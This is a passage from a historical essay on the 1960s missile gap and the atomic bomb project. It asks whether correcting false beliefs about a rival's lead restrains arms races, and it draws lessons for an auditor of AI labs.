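McNamara's planning method explains some of the rest. He expected the Soviet Union to have between 200 and 400 ICBMs in mid-1964. The United States would have about 850, enough to match the Soviet force even if the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast came true. In the 1967 speech he defended the principle that security depends on preparing for the worst plausible case.

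For someone who plans this way, lowering the worst case matters more than lowering the best guess. An auditor's threshold might therefore influence a frightened lab more than an average would, because it rules out the extreme possibilities, though only for the present. McNamara wrote that a new Minuteman would take about 26 months to order and deploy, so in 1961 he had to decide what he would need in 1964. The corrected estimate did not forecast Soviet numbers beyond mid-1963. Labs that order chips and data centres years ahead would have the same worry about the future, even if they learned that nobody leads by three months today.

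Better information did support some restraint. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 long-range missiles by 1967, while McNamara proposed 1,887, and their plans would have cost nearly a third more over five years. He rejected their plans mainly because the extra missiles would destroy few extra targets. He also noted that the Soviet build-up was "deliberately paced, not a crash program", and trusted American intelligence to spot any surge in time to respond. So he funded the capacity to make over 60 Minuteman missiles a month, as a reserve, without ordering all the missiles the Air Force wanted.

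Politics also delayed any slowdown. In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, advised President Johnson that Congress and the public might now accept a slower build-up if the president backed it strongly. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, he added that spreading out production of the improved Minuteman would allow more testing first, and so avoid the costly modifications that other missile programmes had needed. This is the clearest sign in these records that haste had led to less careful work, and it dates from more than two years after the correction.

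The Soviet Union kept building missiles after Americans announced that it was behind. It had 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972, according to a US estimate on The Black Vault, a site that collects declassified documents. It may have been responding to the American build-up. But according to the 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers and had begun urgent work on a better missile in about 1958, so they might have built a large force anyway.

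### Other explanations

In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that doesn't know its rival's position and thinks it is probably behind takes risks, while one that can see it is far behind gives up. They use the missile gap as an example of the first case, and suggest that the United States might have held back if Khrushchev had backed up his claims.

Sputnik makes that doubtful. Both Sputnik and the missile test of August 1957 backed Soviet claims with proof, and the Americans responded by speeding up. One possible reply is that the space race was close, whereas the supposed missile gap was wide. But the same officials were reacting to both at once, with overlapping programmes. They feared for their country's survival as well as the loss of a prize, and nothing in the records suggests that they would have accepted second place in missiles, however wide the gap.

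The model also assumes that each state judges its rival from the correct odds, and in this case the odds were wrong. The authors distinguish races for a new technology from races to accumulate more of an existing one. For the second kind, they note, earlier models tend to find that better information lowers the risk. The race to build the first ICBM was of the first kind, and the later buildup of ICBMs was of the second.

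The timing is the strongest evidence that the false belief was not the only cause. The United States had about 40 ICBMs when it learned the truth, and it built most of the thousand afterwards. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence could have delayed these weapons. That is plausible for 1958, before the programmes had budgets, factories and supporters in Congress. Good intelligence had arrived by 1961, and it led the United States to trim its plans but not reverse them.

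The same pattern appears in the bomb project, where the correction came at the end of 1944, when most of the work was done. But these are only two cases, and in both the government had other reasons to continue. For the bomb project, these were Japan and perhaps the Soviet Union. In the other case, they were Berlin and the uncertain size of future Soviet forces. We also can't know what Roosevelt would have done if he had had Rosbaud's report in 1942. Historians pay more attention to races that ran their course than to ones that faded when a rumour proved false, so the famous cases will make corrections look less effective than they are.

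We can learn more from these cases about what a correction needs in order to work than about how much it would achieve. The fear of a German atomic bomb lasted because nobody could rule out that Germany had found a shortcut, and the fear of Soviet missiles lasted until satellites could photograph enough of the country to show how few there were. Both times, a few officials learned the truth first and had reasons to keep it quiet. An auditor with access to every AI lab could report much sooner, before the labs had built their plans around a rival's imaginary lead.
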